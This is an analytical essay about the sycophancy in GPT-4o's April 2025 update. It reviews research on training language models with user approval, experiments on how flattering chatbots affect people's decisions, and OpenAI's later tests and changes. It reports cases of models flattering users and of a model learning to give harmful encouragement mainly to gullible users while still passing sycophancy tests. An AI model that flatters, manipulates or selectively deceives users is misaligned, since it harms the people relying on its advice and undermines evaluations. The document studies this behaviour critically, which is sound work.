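Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, another language model supplied their ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the results. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal and approved of answers that gave it, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging them.

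The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them, while treating the others properly. The model often did no worse on standard sycophancy tests than it had before training.

OpenAI could have learned from this that a thumbs-based reward was risky and that general tests might miss the damage. But the experiment differed from the April update. Williams and colleagues designed the users so that harmful validation would earn approval, and they collected fresh ratings after every round, which let the model exploit whatever earned approval. OpenAI has not described repeated rounds like these. The April flattery was also so indiscriminate that it became a joke within days, while the model in the experiment behaved well with almost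 everybody and would have been much harder to catch.

### Flattery before any approval

More recent research complicates the view that sycophancy comes from human approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, testing the copies developers had released after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

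One of the tests measures how often a model emotionally validates people who ask for advice. In every model family, the rate rose sharply during fine-tuning, when nobody is rating the model's answers. If GPT-4o followed the same pattern, it had much of its warmth before any user gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that studies disagree about where sycophancy originates because a single score can easily mix up two behaviours. Models trained only to predict text already shift their answers towards a claim in the question, and they shift further if the claim comes from a professor than from someone unreliable. But these models mostly stand by an answer when a user simply objects to it, and dropping a correct answer under such an objection becomes common only after post-training.

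The open models in both studies are small, with at most eight billion parameters. Approval may also have influenced some of them indirectly because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI also fine-tunes partly on answers written by existing models, so GPT-4o could have inherited flattery in the same way.

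These findings concern why models are sycophantic at all. Even if they apply to GPT-4o, they don't explain why the April version was so much more sycophantic than the one before it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked again at human judgements, this time separating warranted from unwarranted agreement. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The differences were often largest where the user was right and agreement was warranted.

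The exception was in a dataset called Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, so it resembles ChatGPT's ratings more than the other two datasets do. The difference was 3.4 points in the dataset where paid workers acted as if they had written the prompt, and −2.3 in the third, for which researchers recruited people in five countries to study their differing values. This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

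The Meta study also identifies two causes of sycophancy that don't require user approval. One is automated judging, in which some companies have a language model score answers against written criteria during training. When the researchers asked for criteria that would reward supportiveness, the resulting text favoured answers that "validate their views". They also trained a small model on 20 sets of criteria chosen because they looked likely to cause sycophancy. Its rate of unwarranted agreement rose to 39.9 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, but it shows that developers can unintentionally reward flattery.

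Memory is the other factor, and it matters more here because OpenAI changed it in April. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to tempt them into agreeing. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14, by an average of seven percentage points, and by 21 in the smaller GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had found no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. These results are some evidence that it does, but the users were invented, so the study can't show how much ChatGPT's real memories mattered. Some of the April flattery may therefore have come from memory as the model answered, rather than from the reward used in training.

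### The March version had the same fault

The biggest problem with blaming the new approval signal for the flattery is that the March version also flattered people, as Altman admitted and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward in April, that reward can't explain the flattery in March.

User approval can still explain why April was worse. Shapira and colleagues' result implies that rewarding agreement has the most effect when the model already agrees fairly often, and the March version suggests that GPT-4o did. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, but it doesn't say whether HH started from the March version or an earlier model. Either way, HH could have learned to agree too often if OpenAI had included the March version's answers in its training examples.

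User approval could also have affected both versions through OpenAI's A/B tests, without any reward signal. A company that makes several versions and keeps the one people like best selects for approval, much as Shapira and colleagues did when they kept the highest-scoring of several answers. Fortune quotes an observer who suspected that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons, even though users hate flattery once it is everywhere. If that is right, each update could have become a little more flattering than the last even if OpenAI had never trained on thumbs-up ratings.

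This second route makes it more likely that user approval helped shape the answers people got in April. We don't know how much the thumbs signal changed the model, but users' preference for HH was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing it. However, the A/B test compared whole models, including their coding and mathematics, so it can't show that users preferred HH *because* it flattered them.

Training on user approval probably increased the flattery in April. The theory shows how it could, Meta's experiment shows that a modest weight on approval changes how a deployed chatbot talks, and both OpenAI and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries considered it a cause. The evidence doesn't show that approval was the main cause, and it probably wasn't the only one.

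### Indifference by degrees

GPT-4o's training rewarded accuracy as well as approval, so it was never wholly indifferent to whether an answer gave people good reasons. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats indifference to truth as a matter of degree and tries to measure how far models shift towards it after training on human feedback. The bad business plan can illustrate such a shift.

Add a good plan to the example and keep the scoring the same. The primary signal gives 0.8 to whichever answer the plan deserves and 0.5 to the other. The approval signal gives praise 0.9 and criticism 0.4, whatever the plan is like. With β at 5 and even starting odds, the chance of praise is then:

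| Weight on primary signal | Weight on approval signal | Bad plan | Good plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 33% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 92% | 92% |

D, the difference between the last two columns, measures how much the model's praise depends on the plan's quality. It falls from 64 points to 26 when the weights are equal, and to zero when only approval counts. The model becomes less responsive to reasons gradually, with no sudden drop. With equal weights, its praise still carries some information about the plan, but much less than a user would probably assume.

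Only part of the extra praise for the bad plan comes from the approval signal. If OpenAI had halved the weight on the primary signal and added nothing in its place, praise would have risen from 18 to 32 per cent, because training would have pushed less hard against a habit the model already had. Adding the approval signal raises it to 62 per cent. OpenAI's account includes both the weaker check and the reward for pleasing people, but Klenk's view treats them differently. Training selected the praise added by the approval signal because users liked it, while the rise to 32 per cent is better called an accident, since that praise merely survived training.

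In this example, approval accounts for 30 of the 62 points, or about half of the undeserved praise, but nobody could tell which of the flattering replies it caused. Similarly, doctors can estimate how many lung cancer cases among smokers are due to smoking, but often can't tell whether a particular patient would have fallen ill anyway. Perhaps GPT-4o would have given the reply about the soggy cereal cafe under any weights.

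Klenk holds that a person either manipulates or doesn't. With a mixed reward, one could call approval decisive when the flattering answer wins with the approval signal but would have lost without it. This is a reasonable cut-off, but where it falls depends on the plan. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer to the bad plan wins easily. But if the plan is merely mediocre, and the primary signal scores candour at 0.8 and praise at 0.7, praise wins by 0.74 to 0.72 with the same weights.

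The same model could therefore be honest about terrible ideas but still manipulate users by overpraising mediocre ones. Users would find this harder to notice than praise for a terrible idea, because a little too much praise for a passable idea sounds like ordinary encouragement. The April update became notorious for praising plainly awful ideas, which suggests that the check on flattery had become very weak. The version OpenAI restored had a stronger check, but user approval might still have determined its answers about mediocre ideas.

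Developers can also combine rewards without a weighted sum, by applying each one to its own set of prompts. Meta's team did this, so the helpfulness and safety rewards played no part on the prompts it used for hearts. Training of this kind uses several rewards overall but does not reward accuracy on some prompts. OpenAI does not say whether every answer has to satisfy all of its signals.

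## What thumbs-up ratings measure and what agreeable answers do to people

The case that the April update manipulated people depends partly on what makes users click thumbs-up. If they approved only of answers that gave them good reasons, training on their ratings would favour such answers. It would then do little harm, and it would be unfair to call it indifferent to reasons. The case also depends on whether agreeable answers change what people think and do. If they don't, the update manipulated nobody, though it may still have been manipulative in Klenk's sense.

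### When a thumbs-down means something

People ask ChatGPT for many things that they can check. A programmer, for example, can run the code it wrote and give a thumbs-down if it fails. OpenAI presumably had cases like this in mind when it called the thumbs signal "often useful" and said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that people mark down most of the answers that go wrong. They may not mark down an answer they like, even if it is bad for them.

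Someone who asks whether to open a cafe can't check the answer before rating it. They may only find out whether it was right two years later, after they have forgotten the conversation. They may also have wanted encouragement more than an assessment, so a candid answer will disappoint them even if it is right.

A signal can therefore be useful overall and still be misleading about advice. Suppose 80 per cent of ratings concern tasks that users can check, where good answers get a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. The other 20 per cent concern personal plans, where candid answers get a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and flattering ones 80 per cent. If the mix of tasks is the same for good and bad answers, the totals are:

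good answers: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

bad answers: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%

In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt, so the programmers' good judgement would not stop the model from learning to flatter people about their plans. A company looking at the totals would still conclude that users can tell good answers from bad.

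The best public data on real ratings come from Anthropic, whose chatbot, Claude, also has thumbs buttons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They flagged three kinds of conversation: those that could give users false beliefs, those in which users handed their moral judgements over to Claude, and those in which users let Claude make personal decisions or write their most personal messages. All three had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

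The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Approval was again above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's words or taken over its moral judgements. The low approval is partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers looked for. It would still be expected if people mark down bad advice once they have seen the consequences. People who still hold a false belief have no reason to mark down the conversation that gave it to them.

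These figures don't show how the same users would have rated a more candid answer, a serious gap that Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge. People who discuss their private lives with a chatbot might simply rate generously, though the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area they checked.

They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers had little effect on how likely Claude was to take over a user's judgement. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that a reward built on broader criteria can avoid the bias in raw ratings and still not correct the behaviour.

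People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire about chatbots that researchers had made more or less sycophantic, and their scores for the two kinds differed by more than two standard deviations. But in the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants often called chatbots that merely echoed them "objective", "fair" or "honest". The results may differ because participants were asked different questions. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons give users no obvious way to report that an answer was flattering, even if they could have recognised it when asked.

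### Why the A/B users liked it

The users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred HH, but within days of its release the company's "most vocal users hated it", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Both can be true, because an A/B test shows only which version does better on average. If 60 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had preferred HH and 40 per cent the March version, HH would have won comfortably, but 200 million people would have disliked the change, and a tiny fraction of them could have posted many complaints on Reddit.

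Perhaps the people who complained were not typical users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found serious concern about sycophancy in only about 9.5 per cent of the discussions it examined, and some users valued ChatGPT's validation as a cheap substitute for therapy. If this explanation is right, a random sample of users would have kept giving HH good ratings over the weekend of 26 and 27 April, while the screenshots were spreading.

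Or people may have tired of the flattery, since compliments are hard to take seriously by the twentieth in two days. OpenAI could check this by plotting users' ratings against the number of answers they had already received from HH. The closest experiment gives the idea little support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot twelve times over three weeks. People given a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks went by, while their mood after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly. But that chatbot may have been less effusive than HH.

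Another possibility is that users liked the praise until they saw what everyone else was getting. Someone whose plan ChatGPT had called brilliant might value the praise less after learning that the chatbot had said the same about "shit on a stick". People in the A/B test had seen few such screenshots. If this explanation is right, ratings should have dropped as the jokes spread, as much for newcomers to HH as for people who had used it since Thursday, and dropped less in languages the jokes hadn't reached. Some people may also have mocked the flattery in public but kept enjoying it in private. To find them, OpenAI would have to compare what individual complainers posted with how they rated the answers they received.

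All of this assumes that the A/B users liked the flattery, but they may have liked HH despite it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people talk to either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, each in an ordinary version and a more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic versions 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, but rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points. With differences like these, a better model could flatter people more than they want and still win an A/B test. HH may have won on science and coding, and OpenAI could find out by splitting the A/B results by subject. If HH won on coding but lost on personal advice, its flattery did not help it win.

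Ibrahim and colleagues got a different result when they let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. However, the alternatives were a neutral chatbot and one that challenged the user, whereas even the ordinary version in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment flattered people. People may want some validation but not ever more of it. The choice between HH and the March version was closer to the one Conlon and Schwardmann studied, since both versions already flattered users.

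OpenAI has not published the thumbs ratings from that weekend, which could settle some of these questions.

### Experiments on agreement

In a study published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with people, using posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had agreed that the writer was at fault, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51 per cent of cases on average.

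The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, after registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had blamed but GPT-4o had sided with. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

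After discussing a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of their messages to the other person in the conflict after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after an agreeable one.

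Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Users would probably have given a thumbs-up to the same replies that made people less willing to apologise. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it swayed them about as much.

The weakness of these experiments is that every participant heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism humbling people rather than praise misleading them. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

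Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral comparison by having a second program strip the validating language out of the chatbot's answers. Some of the effects disappeared with this comparison. In one of their studies, of 1,099 people, participants who had a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than participants who had a neutral one. In the three-week trial of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

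They did report stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, and they became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with them. The researchers had chosen topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They built all their chatbots on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is closely related to HH.

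In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults a series of decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in stocks or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot was plainly sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it still mentioned things they had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push their choices further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate.

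With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and the moderating effect almost disappeared, so people's choices ended up about where they would have been without advice. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, it made people more confident in their decisions and seemed to improve their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

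The harm an agreeable answer does therefore depends on what it replaces. Someone who asked HH about a quarrel may have lost a useful correction if they would otherwise have asked a candid friend, but may have lost nothing if they would have asked nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann's results apply best to decisions about money and games, where nobody's self-respect is at stake. They say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity, and many of the alarming reports from April concerned illness, relationships and beliefs about oneself.

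In two of the studies, the substance of an answer mattered more than its tone. Cheng and colleagues found that making a reply warmer and more human did not change how right people thought they were. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. The model probably influenced people more when it sided with them against a partner or a doctor than when it used words like "genius" and "amazing", which drew most of the mockery in April.

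### Heavy users of ChatGPT

On 21 March 2025, five weeks before the update, OpenAI published research it had done with the MIT Media Lab on how ChatGPT affects people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a November 2024 survey answered by 4,076 users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The 1,743 exceptionally heavy users among them were slightly more likely than the other respondents to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more distressed at the thought of a change in its voice or personality.

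For the other half of the project, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), these assignments had no significant effect, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

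Nobody assigned people to heavy use, so the trial can't show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, or something else, such as losing a job, may make people lonely and also give them more free time. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the findings about heavy use as "correlations, while not causal".

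Even combined with the report that HH brought people back more often, this does not show that HH made people lonelier or more dependent. The link between heavier use and those outcomes is a correlation, and people had HH for days, not a month. The researchers also never varied how agreeable ChatGPT was. They collected their data before OpenAI released the March version, so their results can serve at most as a baseline for judging what came later.

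### The few days in April

Most people had HH for little more than two days before OpenAI changed its system prompt. That is long enough to send an angry message or skip some medication, but most of the harms that worry researchers, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, take longer to develop.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries uncovered mental health crises among people who used the chatbot, and nine of the people in crisis went to hospital. The reporters describe people who returned to the chatbot daily through the spring and summer, but for most of that time these people would have been talking to versions other than HH. HH could have made an existing crisis worse, but nobody has shown that it did.

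The lack of a well-documented victim is weak evidence that there were none. If HH had led one user in a million into a seriously bad decision, that would be about 500 people. Most of them would have had no reason to suspect the update or tell a journalist. Someone who left a partner that weekend after a long talk with ChatGPT may still think it gave good advice.

OpenAI is better placed than anyone to find out. If it assigned users to the A/B test at random, as companies normally do, it has already run the experiment that outside researchers lack. It could compare how often people in the two groups later wrote that they had quit a job, stopped a treatment or regretted something ChatGPT had encouraged. Staff would not need to read private chats, because automated classifiers could search for these signs, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues did with Claude's conversations. OpenAI could also compare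 what users wrote before, during and after their time with HH, because nearly everyone went from the March version to HH and back within a week.

OpenAI has published no such analysis, so the only reported effect of HH on people's behavior is that users who got it in A/B tests returned more often.

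## What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two statements after the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it trains its models, how it reviews them before launch, what it tells users, and what it lets them choose.

| What it affects | What OpenAI promised | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback | 29 April |
| Training | Steer models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts | 29 April |
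| Review | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | 2 May |
| Review | Let bad behaviour block a launch even if A/B tests look good | 2 May |
| Review | Give hands-on testing more weight | 2 May |
| Review | Sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first | 2 May |
| Disclosure | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | 2 May |
| User control | Offer several default personalities and real-time feedback | 29 April |

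OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too little attention to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year. It said this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

### A reward for not flattering

The clearest change to training came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI had promised to train against sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes a direct way of doing so. Engineers took conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal.

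OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might draw flattering replies, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the main GPT-5 model's responses were sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75 per cent less often among paying users.

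These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and doesn't explain what the scores count. If it used the same scoring method for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that method detects. OpenAI also gives only relative figures for real traffic, so a fall of 69 per cent could mean a drop from 10 per cent of responses to about 3, or from 1 per cent to 0.3. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH. It could show how unusual HH was by running the same test on HH and the March version.

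The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to check because OpenAI hasn't published how it measures satisfaction or how much weight it gives that measure. The promise may also be hard to keep. Han and colleagues at Meta could predict very accurately which versions of their chatbot would get more hearts, but they warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to model.

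Judging a model by longer-term results may not weaken the incentive to please people, either. In Meta's data, users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5 per cent. These are correlations over a short period, but they provide no evidence that answers people like immediately drive them away later.

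OpenAI had less to change in the Model Spec, which already prohibited sycophancy. The problem in April was that training had not made GPT-4o follow the Spec. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching a later model the Spec through many varied examples of how its principles apply in real situations. The Spec now also covers how models should behave with teenagers, and OpenAI says its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

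### Thumbs ratings today

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI still trains its models on thumbs ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback, but did not promise to stop using it. Its more recent descriptions of training data mention information that users "provide or generate", which might include ratings or might mean only the text of their conversations.

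User approval did have a role in GPT-5. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router, a program that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including "preference rates for responses", measured correctness and when users switched models. If users preferred one model's gentler answers about their relationships, the router could learn to send such questions to that model.

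OpenAI also uses feedback in a way that is much less open to flattery. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. A grading model with web access checks the new model's answers to the same prompts. User complaints are used to choose the prompts but not to judge the new answers, so a model isn't marked down for stating an unwelcome truth. The test can't do much to catch flattery like the response to the soggy cereal cafe, though, because nobody can look up whether an idea "has potential".

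### Launch tests after GPT-5

OpenAI kept its promise for the GPT-5 launch by testing the model for sycophancy. But the later system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant don't include a sycophancy score, and neither do the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI may still run the test, but the public can't follow the trend.

These cards report related tests instead. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and says this cut by 65 to 80 per cent the responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. It also began testing each model for "emotional reliance", meaning responses that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. That test overlaps with testing for sycophancy, but a model that praised every business plan could still pass it.

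OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 even though it scored worse than the model it replaced on emotional reliance and mental health. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the new model as "more conversational" than its predecessor and reports that the share of acceptable responses fell from 98.6 to 94.5 per cent on emotional reliance and from 94.4 to 88.3 per cent on mental health. Early A/B measurements also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it was investigating.

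Unlike in April, OpenAI had measured the problem before the launch and published the decline. The new model was still far better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which had scored 68.8 per cent on emotional reliance. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the failure rate on emotional reliance had roughly quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent, and OpenAI still launched the model. It hasn't said how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch.

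Later models did better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduces tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 99.2 per cent on emotional reliance, compared with 95.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on its predecessor in the same kind of test.

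OpenAI does block models for some kinds of behaviour. After a security incident involving earlier models, it introduced alignment tests that models like GPT-6 Astra have to pass before staff can use them internally. But those tests concern behaviour closer to hacking than to flattery, and none of these cards describes a launch that OpenAI stopped because a model was sycophantic. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant also don't mention an alpha phase or what the hands-on testers thought. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would now act if Model Behavior said that a model felt off.

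OpenAI has done better on disclosure. It now publishes system cards even for fairly small updates and lists what got worse. The cards are otherwise detailed, so it is odd that they don't include a sycophancy score.

### What outside testers found

Some of the evidence that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o comes from outside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its study of heavy users also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

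Tests from 2026 gave mixed results for later models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy in recent models, including OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, on the kind of test that Sharma and colleagues used in 2023, which it attributes to the test having become too easy. On a newer test of social sycophancy, which looks at whether a model protects the user's self-image, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing half the time in quarrels where the user was at fault. That sample was tiny, but a model could plausibly learn to defend a correct quiz answer and still side with users in their quarrels.

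*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in multi-turn conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight. However, in conversations designed to test for coldness, it raised GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.9 to 25.5 per cent. About half of the new failures across the models were severe. A company can evidently make its chatbot less sycophantic by changing a few sentences in the system prompt, but the chatbot will then lecture some users who need sympathy.

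*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' responses to people describing conflicts and ranked GPT-5.4 around the middle for sycophancy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. Many of the models validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

GPT-5 also did fairly well in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), which asked four models about an intervention in dementia care that risked deceiving patients. The researchers increased the social pressure over five versions of the prompt and scored each response against seven criteria, such as whether it mentioned that risk. GPT-5's average score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, but was still the highest under the most pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell less, from 5.2 to 3.2. Mistral Large fell from 6.0 to 0.2 and ended up helping to carry out the plan with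 hardly any criticism.

OpenAI's newer models are therefore probably much less sycophantic than GPT-4o was, but they still give in under pressure and tend to take the user's side. None of these tests included HH, so they can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since April 2025.

### Warmer personalities and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, which was less flattering. Many users did not want the new model, and some complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

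By mid-October 2025, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". It also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, and said a new council of outside experts would consider how these might affect users' well-being.

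Letting people choose a tone fulfils a promise OpenAI made in April, and it could make manipulation less likely. Someone who has selected "friendly" has less reason to mistake a warm reply for a judgement about their work. But people who ask for a friendly chatbot haven't asked it to tell them a bad plan is good. The choice protects them only if the personalities differ in tone but not in their assessment of the plan, and OpenAI hasn't published sycophancy scores for each personality.

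OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move over tasks such as "creative ideation". Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT every day, that would still be hundreds of thousands of users. The percentage also understates the demand, because people without a subscription could not choose the model.

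Some users were distraught at losing GPT-4o. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that one woman mourned the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called OpenAI's decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who tried to build their own versions.

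By then GPT-4o was notorious for flattery, so most of the protesters presumably knew its reputation and wanted it anyway. This is some evidence that their attachment did not depend on being fooled, but it isn't conclusive, because people can know that a friend flatters everyone and still believe the friend's compliments to them.

Like the rollback, the retirement of GPT-4o is some evidence that OpenAI cared about more than user approval. But few people still used the model, and Small notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits mentioned it, so OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to retire it.

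### Code Orange

The pressure to make ChatGPT more engaging continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told the reporters that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

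OpenAI could meet its target for daily users without flattering anyone, for instance by making ChatGPT faster or better at coding. The target is also not a reward signal, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI trained a model on it. But it affects the people who choose between models. If they have to choose between a candid version and a warmer one that brings more people back each day, much as they did in April, they now have a target that the warmer one would help them meet.

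GPT-5.1 Instant, which was more conversational and scored lower on emotional reliance, came out within weeks of the message. The timing fits the idea that growth targets influenced the launch, but OpenAI had presumably started work on the model before the message and may simply have been responding to complaints that GPT-5 was cold.

### Can a launch test make a model care about reasons?

A sycophancy test before launch could have kept HH from the public, but if training rewards approval, any praise that passes the test is still there because people like it. Similarly, a newspaper that pays its reporters by the click may be accurate because an editor rejects false stories, but the reporters still write whatever gets clicks. A model that passes the test could therefore be more honest but no less indifferent, by Klenk's definition.

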